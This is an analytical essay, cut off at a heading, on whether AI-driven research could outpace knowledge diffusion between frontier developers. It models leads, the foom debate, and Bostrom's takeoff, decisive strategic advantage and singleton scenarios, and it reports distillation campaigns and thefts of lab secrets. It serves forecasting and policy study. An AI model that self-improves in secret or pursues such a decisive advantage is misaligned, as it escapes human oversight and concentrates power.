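# How fast AI research could progress, and whether it could outrun the spread of knowledge between AI developers

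## The question and the measures it needs

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. When one of these frontier developers makes an advance, the others usually match it months later. They read its publications, hire its staff, study its product or arrive at the same idea on their own. This spread of knowledge is called diffusion, and the diffusion lag is the time a follower takes to reach a capability after the leader does.

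Suppose followers take six months to match any advance the leader makes. While research moves at a steady pace, they stay six months of progress behind. If the leader then hands much of its research to AI systems and the work goes ten times as fast, the same six-month lag would leave followers behind by what would once have been five years of progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists this among the dangers of using AI to build better AI, because a wider gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Whether the gap could widen this way depends on how fast research can go, and on whether the lag would stay at six months once followers also have strong AI systems.

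The idea that machines could design better machines dates back at least to the 1950s, when I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, was writing about it. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" once people could set a good enough machine to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it for a larger and more economical design. By "explosive" he meant only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which doesn't specify a timescale. He wrote a few lines about rivalry, saying that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would presumably decide to join into one. The version that people now cite is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent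 Machine* (1965), in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine would design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the process can fizzle if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if some other necessary input runs short, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Competition became a central concern in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one small project could improve its AI fast enough to outcompete the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange.

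### How a developer makes a model

Most of today's leading models are large language models, which are programs with a vast number of adjustable values. Training adjusts these values until the program predicts text well and, later, performs tasks well.

The work starts with research, in which someone proposes a change to the network's design, the training procedure or the mix of data. Engineers test the change by training small models with and without it, using the same amount of computing power for each. Changes that pass go on to larger trials, because small trials can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has remarked that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale, according to a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. Other ideas may fail in small trials but work at large scale. Training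 a model to reason before it answers, the post suggests, would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 and helped only with far larger ones. A developer therefore needs a good deal of computing power just to find out which ideas work.

The team then settles on a design and begins the final training run. In this stage, called pre-training, thousands of chips process an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but often responds poorly to users. Post-training turns it into a usable product. The model learns from people's ratings of its answers and practises on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. The developer's researchers and engineers run this work, and outside firms such as Surge AI and Scale AI supply training data. Finally, staff test the model for quality and dangerous abilities,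 and the company releases it.

Because release is the last stage, a leading developer's researchers can use a model before anyone outside has seen it, so a lag measured between public releases may miss part of the lead. The stages also differ in how much AI help could shorten them. An AI system can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run, and a large training run occupies its chips for weeks. These steps limit how short the generation time can be, which is the time for one full round in which an AI system helps produce an improved system that can start the next round.

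### Compute and efficiency

Compute, the field's word for computing power, has several uses. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Experimental compute is used for trial runs and tests. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, whether for paying customers or the developer's own research staff. All three use the same stock of chips, so a developer that runs more experiments has less compute left for its next big model or its customers.

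Better methods let a developer get more from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with half the compute, *A* has doubled. Algorithmic progress is growth in *A*. The name is slightly misleading, as the Epoch AI post notes, because much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Here the term covers both.

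Multiplying efficiency by training compute gives effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = A \times \text{training compute}$$

with *A* set to 1 for some reference method. Take invented figures. Last year's method needed 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain test score, and this year's method needs a quarter of that, so *A* has risen from 1 to 4. The developer also has more chips and spends 2 × 10²⁵ operations on its new model. Effective compute is 4 × 2 × 10²⁵, or 8 × 10²⁵. The new model should be about as capable as one that last year's method would have produced with eight times last year's budget.

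This bookkeeping assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but the saving can vary with scale. In experiments described in the Epoch AI post, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer (the network design behind current language models) with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Frontier developers use far more compute than this, so extrapolating to their scale is uncertain. If the pattern holds there, *A* has no single value, and a follower that copies an idea but has fewer chips gains less from it than the leader does.

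Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different distortion. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, and its training took about 3% of the compute used to train the original. The usual accounting leaves out the large model's compute, so this counts as a gain in efficiency of more than thirtyfold. But distillation requires an existing large model. It reduces the compute needed to reach a known capability, but by itself it does not let a developer reach a higher one with the same compute. A fast measured rise in *A* can therefore partly reflect followers catching up using less compute, with no matching advance at the frontier.

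### Two measures of capability

Efficiency is defined against a fixed level of capability, so measuring efficiency requires measuring capability. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a set of test questions or tasks with known answers. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time. Early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum, so it can distinguish only the models in between.

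The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It works much like the statistics behind school examinations in which pupils sit different papers. Each model *m* gets a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and the method looks for the values that best reproduce the observed scores through

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

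where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half on it. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the scale can link an old model to a recent one even if the two never took the same test. The zero point and the size of a point are conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius. A difference of ten points has a meaning on this scale. "Twice as capable" has none.

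METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to picture. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and sets AI systems the same tasks. It then fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a skilled person two hours in ten minutes, or fail a different two-hour task every time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter for the same model.

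Cunningham and colleagues call both measures common but flawed. Developers can tune their models to do well on tests, so that scores rise faster than usefulness. According to the Epoch AI post, this calls for slightly more scepticism about fast progress, but not much, since models do carry some of their skill over to other work. A single number also cannot show which abilities improved. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. A leading developer could move far ahead in narrow capabilities but much less in broad ones.

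### Doubling times

Writers on AI progress state growth either as a factor per year or as a doubling time, the time in which a measured quantity doubles. A quantity that grows by a factor *x* each year has a doubling time of

$$\frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln x}\ \text{months.}$$

A quantity that doubles every year has a doubling time of 12 months. The doubling time is 7.6 months if the quantity triples every year, 6 if it quadruples and 3.6 if it grows tenfold. Doubling times are safer than yearly growth factors for describing speed. If efficiency quadruples every year and research then goes ten times as fast, ten years' growth fits into one, so efficiency grows by a factor of 4¹⁰ (about a million) in a year, not by a factor of 40. The doubling time simply falls from 6 months to 0.6.

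A doubling time means little unless we know what is doubling. In one year, the invented developer's efficiency quadruples and its chip stock doubles. It always gives the same share of its chips to training, so its training compute doubles too. We also assume that every quadrupling of effective compute doubles the time horizon, and that every doubling of effective compute adds three points to the capabilities index. These last two rules are made up, but their shape is based on the Epoch AI post, which suggests the index, or the logarithm of the time horizon, as the kind of measure one might plot as a straight line against the scale of training compute.

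| Quantity | What it counts | Growth in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Capability reached per unit of training compute, at a fixed level | Doubles every 6 months |
| Chip stock | Hardware in operation | Doubles every 12 months |
| Effective compute | Efficiency times training compute | Doubles every 4 months |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in human working time | Doubles every 8 months |
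| Capabilities index | Points on a conventional scale | Gains 9 points a year; has no doubling time |

Every row describes the same developer in the same year, so the difference between 8 months and 6 doesn't mean that capability is lagging behind research. Nor is 12 months the true pace just because hardware is the most tangible item in the list. Converting one row to another requires a conversion rate, such as the number of index points that a doubling of effective compute adds. These rates can drift, and researchers have to estimate them from sparse data, since developers often keep their training compute secret.

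The choice of measure also changes how large a lead looks. If the follower is again six months behind, both companies train with equal compute, and efficiency doubles every six months, the leader is twice as efficient. In the invented case, that means a lead of 3 index points and a time horizon 1.4 times as long. If the leader progresses ten times as fast and the lag stays at six months, the lead grows to ten doublings, which is a factor of about 1,000 in efficiency, 30 index points, or a time horizon 32 times as long.

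## What it means for innovation to outrun diffusion

### Two models of catching up

The arithmetic of a lead is short. Let the leader's algorithmic efficiency double every *D* months, and let a follower copy every advance exactly τ months after the leader makes it. The follower does no research of its own, so its efficiency today equals the leader's efficiency τ months ago:

$$A_F(t) = A_L(t-\tau)$$

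In those τ months the leader has completed τ/*D* further doublings, which puts it ahead by a factor of

$$\frac{A_L(t)}{A_F(t)} = 2^{\tau/D}$$

If the lag is four months and *D* is eight months, the leader completes half a doubling during the lag and is 1.4 times as efficient as the follower. If *D* is four months the factor is 2, and if *D* is one month it is 16. If *D* is one week, the leader completes about 17.4 doublings and the factor is about 170,000. A follower could make up for a factor of 1.4 by training on 40% more compute than the leader, but making up for a factor of 16 would take sixteen times the leader's compute, which a close rival is unlikely to have.

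The lead takes time to grow. Suppose *D* drops overnight from eight months to one. For the next four months, the follower is still copying advances from the slow period while the leader works at the new pace. The ratio between them rises from 1.4 to 4.8 after two months and to 16 after four. It then stays at 16, because the follower now improves as fast as the leader.

A fixed lag is a harsh assumption, because the follower learns nothing about the leader's last four months of work however far behind it falls. The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps offered an alternative in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), which was about how education speeds the adoption of new techniques. In their catch-up model, whoever is behind learns faster the further behind they are. Applied to AI developers, the follower closes the gap at a rate φ:

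$$\frac{dA_F}{dt} = \varphi\,(A_L - A_F)$$

Dividing both sides by the follower's efficiency shows that its growth rate is φ times the gap relative to its own level. Let the leader grow at a steady rate *g*. While the gap is small, the follower grows more slowly than the leader and falls back, which enlarges the gap and speeds up its learning. If the gap is very large, the follower grows faster than the leader and regains ground. The gap settles where the two growth rates are equal:

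$$\frac{A_L - A_F}{A_F} = \frac{g}{\varphi}$$

The leader is then ahead by a factor of 1 + *g*/φ. Here *g* is the continuous growth rate, equal to ln 2/*D*.

To compare the models, we can set φ so that the follower would halve its gap every four months if the leader stopped advancing. The leader's advantage in the catch-up model is then 1 + 4/*D*, with *D* in months.

| Leader's efficiency doubles every | Lead with a fixed four-month lag | Lead when the follower halves its gap every four months |
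|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month | 16 | 5 |
| 1 week | about 170,000 | about 18 |

The two models give similar answers when research is slow, but at a one-week doubling time their answers differ by a factor of more than 9,000. This is because some of the leader's newest work reaches the follower immediately in the catch-up model, so faster research also gives the follower more to copy. That fits a world in which staff move often and papers appear quickly, while a fixed lag fits a leader that keeps each method secret until a released product reveals it. The catch-up model also has a weakness at high speed, because a follower keeping pace with weekly doublings has to absorb a doubling's worth of new methods every week.

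Followers also do research. If the follower's own work would raise its efficiency at a rate *s* without any copying, the gap in the catch-up model settles at (*g* − *s*)/φ. With a one-month doubling time and a follower whose own research is half as fast as the leader's, the lead is a factor of 3 instead of 5. This somewhat overstates how much the follower's research narrows the gap, because the follower will discover some things it could have copied anyway.

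Innovation outruns diffusion to the extent that the leader's efficiency doubles many times before a follower can copy its work. In both models, the speed of research matters only relative to the speed of copying. If both become ten times as fast, the lead stays the same, so there is no particular doubling time at which innovation starts to outrun diffusion. If efficiency doubles every week and the follower is one day behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of only 1.1. If efficiency doubles every eight months and the follower is eight years behind, the factor is 4,096. One doubling in the time it takes to copy is a convenient but arbitrary threshold.

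A forecast of very fast research therefore doesn't by itself imply a large lead. AI systems that can write and test code can also rebuild a rival's method from a paper or a rumour, so τ could fall along with *D*. It is much harder to predict how the lag would change than to measure how long it is today.

### Time, capability and dominance

People use "lead" to mean at least three things. A lead in time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's systems are today. The third meaning is a lead large enough to dominate rivals, which writers in this field call a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

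It's easy to switch from one sense of "outrun" to another without noticing. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* retracts an argument that did this. The argument, made in 2019, rested on the assumption that AI would change the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead was plausibly enough for one power to dominate the rest. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, so some project might well start the AI transition with one and keep it.

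A developer with a three-year lead may not keep it if its rival starts gaining ideas faster. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If the rival starts gaining 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 ideas that its rival lacks.

Whether a leading project can keep its lead depends on where its ideas come from. If every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, and projects with more ideas discover new ones faster, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed. The retraction compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart: the distance between them increases, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from discoveries open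 to everyone, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. Holding a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

The catch-up model behaves similarly. When the leader's doubling time falls from eight months to one week, its lead in capability rises from a factor of 1.5 to about 18, while its lead in time falls from nearly five months to about four weeks. The gap between two companies could therefore narrow to a month in time while the follower falls much further behind in capability.

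According to the retraction, one company could still become dominant. Doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough. A commenter added that leaks and spying depend on people and might not speed up as much as the technology does, which would make ideas easier to hoard. According to the reply, this is a real factor, but whether it would outweigh the shrinking of leads measured in time is an open question.

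Neither formula shows how large a lead a developer needs for dominance. That depends on what the leader can do with better AI, how soon it can do it, and what its rivals already have. A sixteenfold advantage in efficiency doesn't give a developer sixteen times the power, and a state with nuclear weapons may be hard to coerce even if its rival has much better AI software.

### Whether improvements would stay with their inventor

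In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky predicted all three kinds of lead together. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debaters' predictions, quotes him predicting a "fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected the resulting system to be far smarter than anything else around and thought it could quickly deliver technologies that would take people decades.

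Like Good's, the argument starts with an AI that can design a better version of itself, which then does the same. Most of the improvements are to algorithms, so the AI doesn't have to wait for new hardware. Yudkowsky's rough estimate was that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The improvements stay inside the AI that makes them, so they compound there while everyone else continues at the old pace.

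The premise that bears on diffusion is that improvements stay where they are made. Yudkowsky defended it in a chapter called "Permitted Possibilities, & Locality". The AI programs of the time had so little in common that he found it hard to imagine any two trading what they had learned. Even two AIs with the same design might have trouble doing so. If each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concept of it, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He thought changes to source code would face the same barrier, since an AI can rewrite its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different design.

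In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked why the most advanced country doesn't pull further ahead if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. This is much the same mechanism as in the catch-up model. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on self-improving AI being an exception to a pattern he accepts for human economies.

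Hanson agrees that growth could become extremely fast, but he disputes the idea that one project would achieve this alone. In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the world economy to go through a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years.

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools for improving tools. It sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the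 mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. It had not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once helps a firm win again. It tends to be smaller when information leaks, when firms buy inputs from one another and when they share standards that let them understand what leaks. He thought information had become much leakier over history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all traces of any others on Earth, but farming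 and industry left much more room for latecomers.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list. He wrote that competitors will also differ more in performance when their designs are very different, or when their output quickly becomes an input to their own improvement. He thought that this feedback explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he couldn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. Much of their disagreement is about this point. Engelbart's tools made his staff somewhat better at building tools but didn't change the staff themselves, whereas an AI that improves its own reasoning changes the researcher. The Engelbart case is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. It still shows that owning the best tools of the day may be worth little without the many small contributions of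 outsiders.

Hanson disputed the claim that AIs would be too different to share improvements, arguing that new technologies start in many forms and then converge as people learn what works. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces fifteen of his objections to the whole scenario, several of which concern how lumpy progress is. Hanson argued that high-level design had made only a modest difference to AI performance in 60 years of research, that improvements in algorithms seemed to follow improvements in hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. He also compared the local explosion to a comic-book plot with a super-villain. The list is terse, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who objected that the cited works support its assertions less strongly than the wording suggests. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*,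 Hanson says the evidence he would like to see is examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to performance.

Hanson has turned out to be closer to right about sharing. Most of the field has settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that developers now routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. They can even average the internal values of two image generators that share an architecture and training data, and get a working blend of both. The review also credits Hanson on hardware, because the AI advances after 2012 depended on rapidly growing amounts of compute. It credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI to arrive before computer simulations of human brains, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first. It concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall.

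This weakens the argument from incompatible designs, but improvements can also stay local because a company keeps them secret. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that if projects share their algorithmic progress or license it for a fee, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever doing so is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely. If they keep it secret, the leading project could at some point have a substantial advantage over the next. Standard designs make a leaked idea easier to use, but they don't cause leaks. Averaging two networks, for instance, requires access to the values inside both.

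Whether an AI's improvements to itself would be harder to copy than a human researcher's depends on what they consist of. If AI systems do research as people do, by writing code and running experiments, they will produce new training recipes and better data, which a rival can use if it obtains them. If an AI instead made thousands of interlocking changes to its own internals that no engineer understood, a rival might learn little from hearing about them. The rival would need to steal the whole model or make the improvements again with its own AI. Recent AI research looks much more like the first case. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about systems far more capable than any that existed when he made it, so recent research can't rule out the second.

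### Comparing the takeoff with the lag

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether a single AI project could win by comparing the lag between rival projects with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. In past races for strategic technologies such as nuclear weapons, one nation typically followed another after years or even decades. If the takeoff is much shorter than the lag, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second begins. The first project could then gain a decisive strategic advantage and form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order.

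Bostrom's comparison is closely related to τ/*D*. If a takeoff consists of twelve doublings of efficiency over two years, a leader four months ahead of its rival finishes two doublings ahead, with 4 times the rival's efficiency. If the same twelve doublings take two weeks, the leader finishes before the rival has started, with 4,096 times the rival's efficiency.

Suppose, though, that progress levels off after the twelve doublings. The rival goes through its own takeoff four months later and arrives at the same place. The leader's advantage lasts, and produces a singleton, only if the leader uses those four months to stop the rival or finds a way to keep improving. The historical comparison with nuclear weapons is also shaky, because a country that wanted one had to build reactors or enrichment plants even after it knew the principle, whereas a thief can copy a trained model in far less time.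 But running many copies of that model takes chips that a follower may not have.

### Whether rivals would already be close behind

Bostrom's argument works best if a project enters the takeoff suddenly, when nobody else has anything similar. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that this is unlikely. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have one that is slightly less intelligent. He claimed that this earlier AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would bring. Developers would see this coming and invest heavily. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier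 somebody would have had good reason to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform it, and earn enormous profits in those six months. The most powerful system would therefore appear among many competitors with systems nearly as good.

Christiano calls this a slow takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he defines it as world output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be a drastic change, since output currently takes about 25 years to double by the essay's estimate. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

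Yudkowsky disputes that a "slightly worse" system would have "almost as much impact". He accepts that some weaker system will come first, but thinks it could have most of the technology and very little of the effect. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was the first that could fly, and no slightly worse atomic bomb existed before the first one. His favourite example is human evolution. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each involved roughly a fourfold increase in neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

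Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for skill at science or technology. Chimpanzees gained little from such skills, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills could go unmade for a long time. AI companies want useful systems and look hard for these changes, which leaves fewer large gains for one group to find by chance. Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee is not very useful because it lacks general intelligence, and that a developer might still find a method that provides general intelligence all at once.

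Christiano's view is the better guide to ordinary technologies that attract heavy investment. Even *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement*, a more recent defence of the sudden jump, concedes that it is rather rare for a very profitable technology to arrive through a breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. Its few exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat from 2025. Most of these are simple products that few people had been working on, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better AI methods. Nuclear chain reactions, which the essay lists as an arguable case, are a more troubling example because they depend on crossing a threshold, and a self-improving AI might have a similar one. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, but this order doesn't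 determine how much time passes between the two.

His conclusion also doesn't show that the followers would keep up, because "close behind" describes a gap in time. A rival four months behind is nearly the leader's equal while research is slow, but it falls far behind in capability if research speeds up and copying doesn't. If several developers start close together, they will probably still be close when research begins to accelerate. To stay close, they would have to copy one another faster as research speeds up.

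## How knowledge passes between AI developers, and how long it takes

What a rival gains from an advance depends on how the advance reaches it. A paper can explain an idea without the engineering needed to use it. A copy of a model's weights, the values set during training, gives the rival a working model but may reveal little about how to make the next one.

### The channels

OpenAI's GPT-3 shows how much a publication can leave out. In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on this language model, which has 175 billion weights. Readers learned its design and size, and that a model trained with far more compute could pick up new tasks from a few examples. OpenAI did not release the weights or the software that had spread the training over many chips. Researchers at Nvidia had to spend time developing such software themselves. They published their code, Megatron-LM, and Meta and AI21 Labs then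 used it to build models of similar size. Meta opened the weights of its version, OPT-175B, to outside researchers in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. Until then, most people who wanted weights like GPT-3's had to train a model themselves.

Knowing the method was not enough for every group to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI, a research collective, tried to do so but stopped at a model with 20 billion weights, even though it had free use of chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. Sid Black, one of its main contributors, later estimated a 40–50% chance that the group would have succeeded with more chips.

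Researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets from one employer to the next in their heads, according to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she says these secrets often come to a few sentences, and perhaps only one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, but people also move to the leading developers, which pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Hiring may therefore bring the leaders as much knowledge as they lose when people leave. These transfers rarely leave a public record, so it is hard to show that a particular person brought a particular method to a new employer.

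Rivals can also learn from a released product, even if its maker explains little. The most useful thing they learn may be that the problem can be solved, because they will then work hard on it when they might otherwise have left it alone. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

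Rivals can also distil a leader's model by sending it many questions and adding the responses to their own training data. Anthropic reported in 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and it judged these to be attempts at distillation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) this way. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, into smaller models.

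Those smaller models keep more of R1's performance in math than in science. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and scores 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scores 94.3% on MATH and 62.1% on GPQA, and one with 1.5 billion weights scores 83.9% and 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation lets a follower get close to the leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distillation can't replace the follower's own training by trial and error, and it stops working if the leader keeps its best model to itself.

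Accusations of distillation can be hard to prove. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be a distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers can follow American ones so quickly, and warns against assuming that Chinese advances depend on theft.

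AI developers' secrets are sometimes stolen. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, was found guilty of taking large volumes of confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. Neither case involved the weights of a leading model, which would be the most valuable thing to steal. Toner estimates that these weights take up several terabytes, so stealing them is difficult but possible.

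Knowledge can leak through shared suppliers even when developers guard their own systems. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to several leading American developers. Toner expects that much of it could help train advanced models. Suppliers also spread knowledge legitimately. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and gains if more of them can train large models, which helps explain why it published Megatron-LM.

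Independent discovery can look like diffusion from outside. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, recalls that colleagues there began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, for their own research on AI safety. GPT-3 then gave the project an "organizational push". DeepMind would probably have built a large language model anyway, but perhaps later. Another researcher who had trained such models guessed that GPT-3 led other laboratories to start this work about a year sooner than they otherwise would have.

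### How fast secrets leak in other industries

The economist Edwin Mansfield tried to measure how quickly firms' technical information leaks to rivals in a study published in 1985. He gathered data from a random sample of 100 American firms with large research budgets in thirteen manufacturing industries. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year of its development.

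These figures depend on what managers believed their rivals knew. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, used similar questions from a survey of firms in Flanders. In test interviews, managers could easily say whether a decision had leaked but struggled to estimate even roughly how long the leak had taken. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen therefore based most of their analysis on whether leaks happened rather than on how long they took. Mansfield's averages are probably best read as "a year or so".

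Learning about a product is also quicker than copying it. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield and his colleagues found that rivals had imitated about 60% of the patented ones within four years. Lags measured by citations are longer still. According to *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, the most common delay before one firm cites another's scientific papers averages 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. A citation comes later than the leak itself, because the second firm first has to do its own work and write it up.

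AI developers seem to be much faster. As the figures below show, followers now often match a leading model's test scores within three to eight months, which is less time than the rivals in Mansfield's study needed just to find out what a firm had decided to develop. This comparison somewhat overstates the speed of AI developers, because Mansfield averaged over many firms and products, while the AI figures usually measure only the first rival to catch up.

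### When the clock starts

A public lag, measured from one release to another, depends partly on how long each developer holds back its finished model. Let *c* be the time between the leader's finishing a model and a follower's finishing an equivalent one. If the leader waits *h*ₗ months before going public and the follower waits *h*ꜰ months, then

$$\text{public lag} = c + h_F - h_L$$

GPT-3 probably finished training in October 2019, seven months before OpenAI published its paper on the model. DeepMind trained Gopher, a somewhat larger model, in November and December 2020. DeepMind finished seven months after OpenAI's paper came out and announced Gopher a year later. The announcements were 19 months apart, but DeepMind had its model about 14 months after OpenAI did, so the publication dates make DeepMind look about five months further behind than it was.

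OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, puts this lag at four months, compared with more than a year between GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3-405B. It calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, although R1 had not fully caught up.

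Four months is only one possible measure of the gap between o1 and R1. Counting from the full o1's release in December 2024, the gap is little more than a month. Counting from the first reports of an OpenAI reasoning project called Q*, in November 2023, it is fourteen months. Which starting date to use depends on the purpose. A customer choosing between products cares about the gap between releases, but a rival government worried about what OpenAI could do in secret would want to count from the earliest working system.

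DeepSeek also developed R1 quickly without matching OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Other developers released reasoning models within months, some using several times less compute than OpenAI. Once people knew the approach worked, repeating it took much less compute than finding it.

### How far behind open models are

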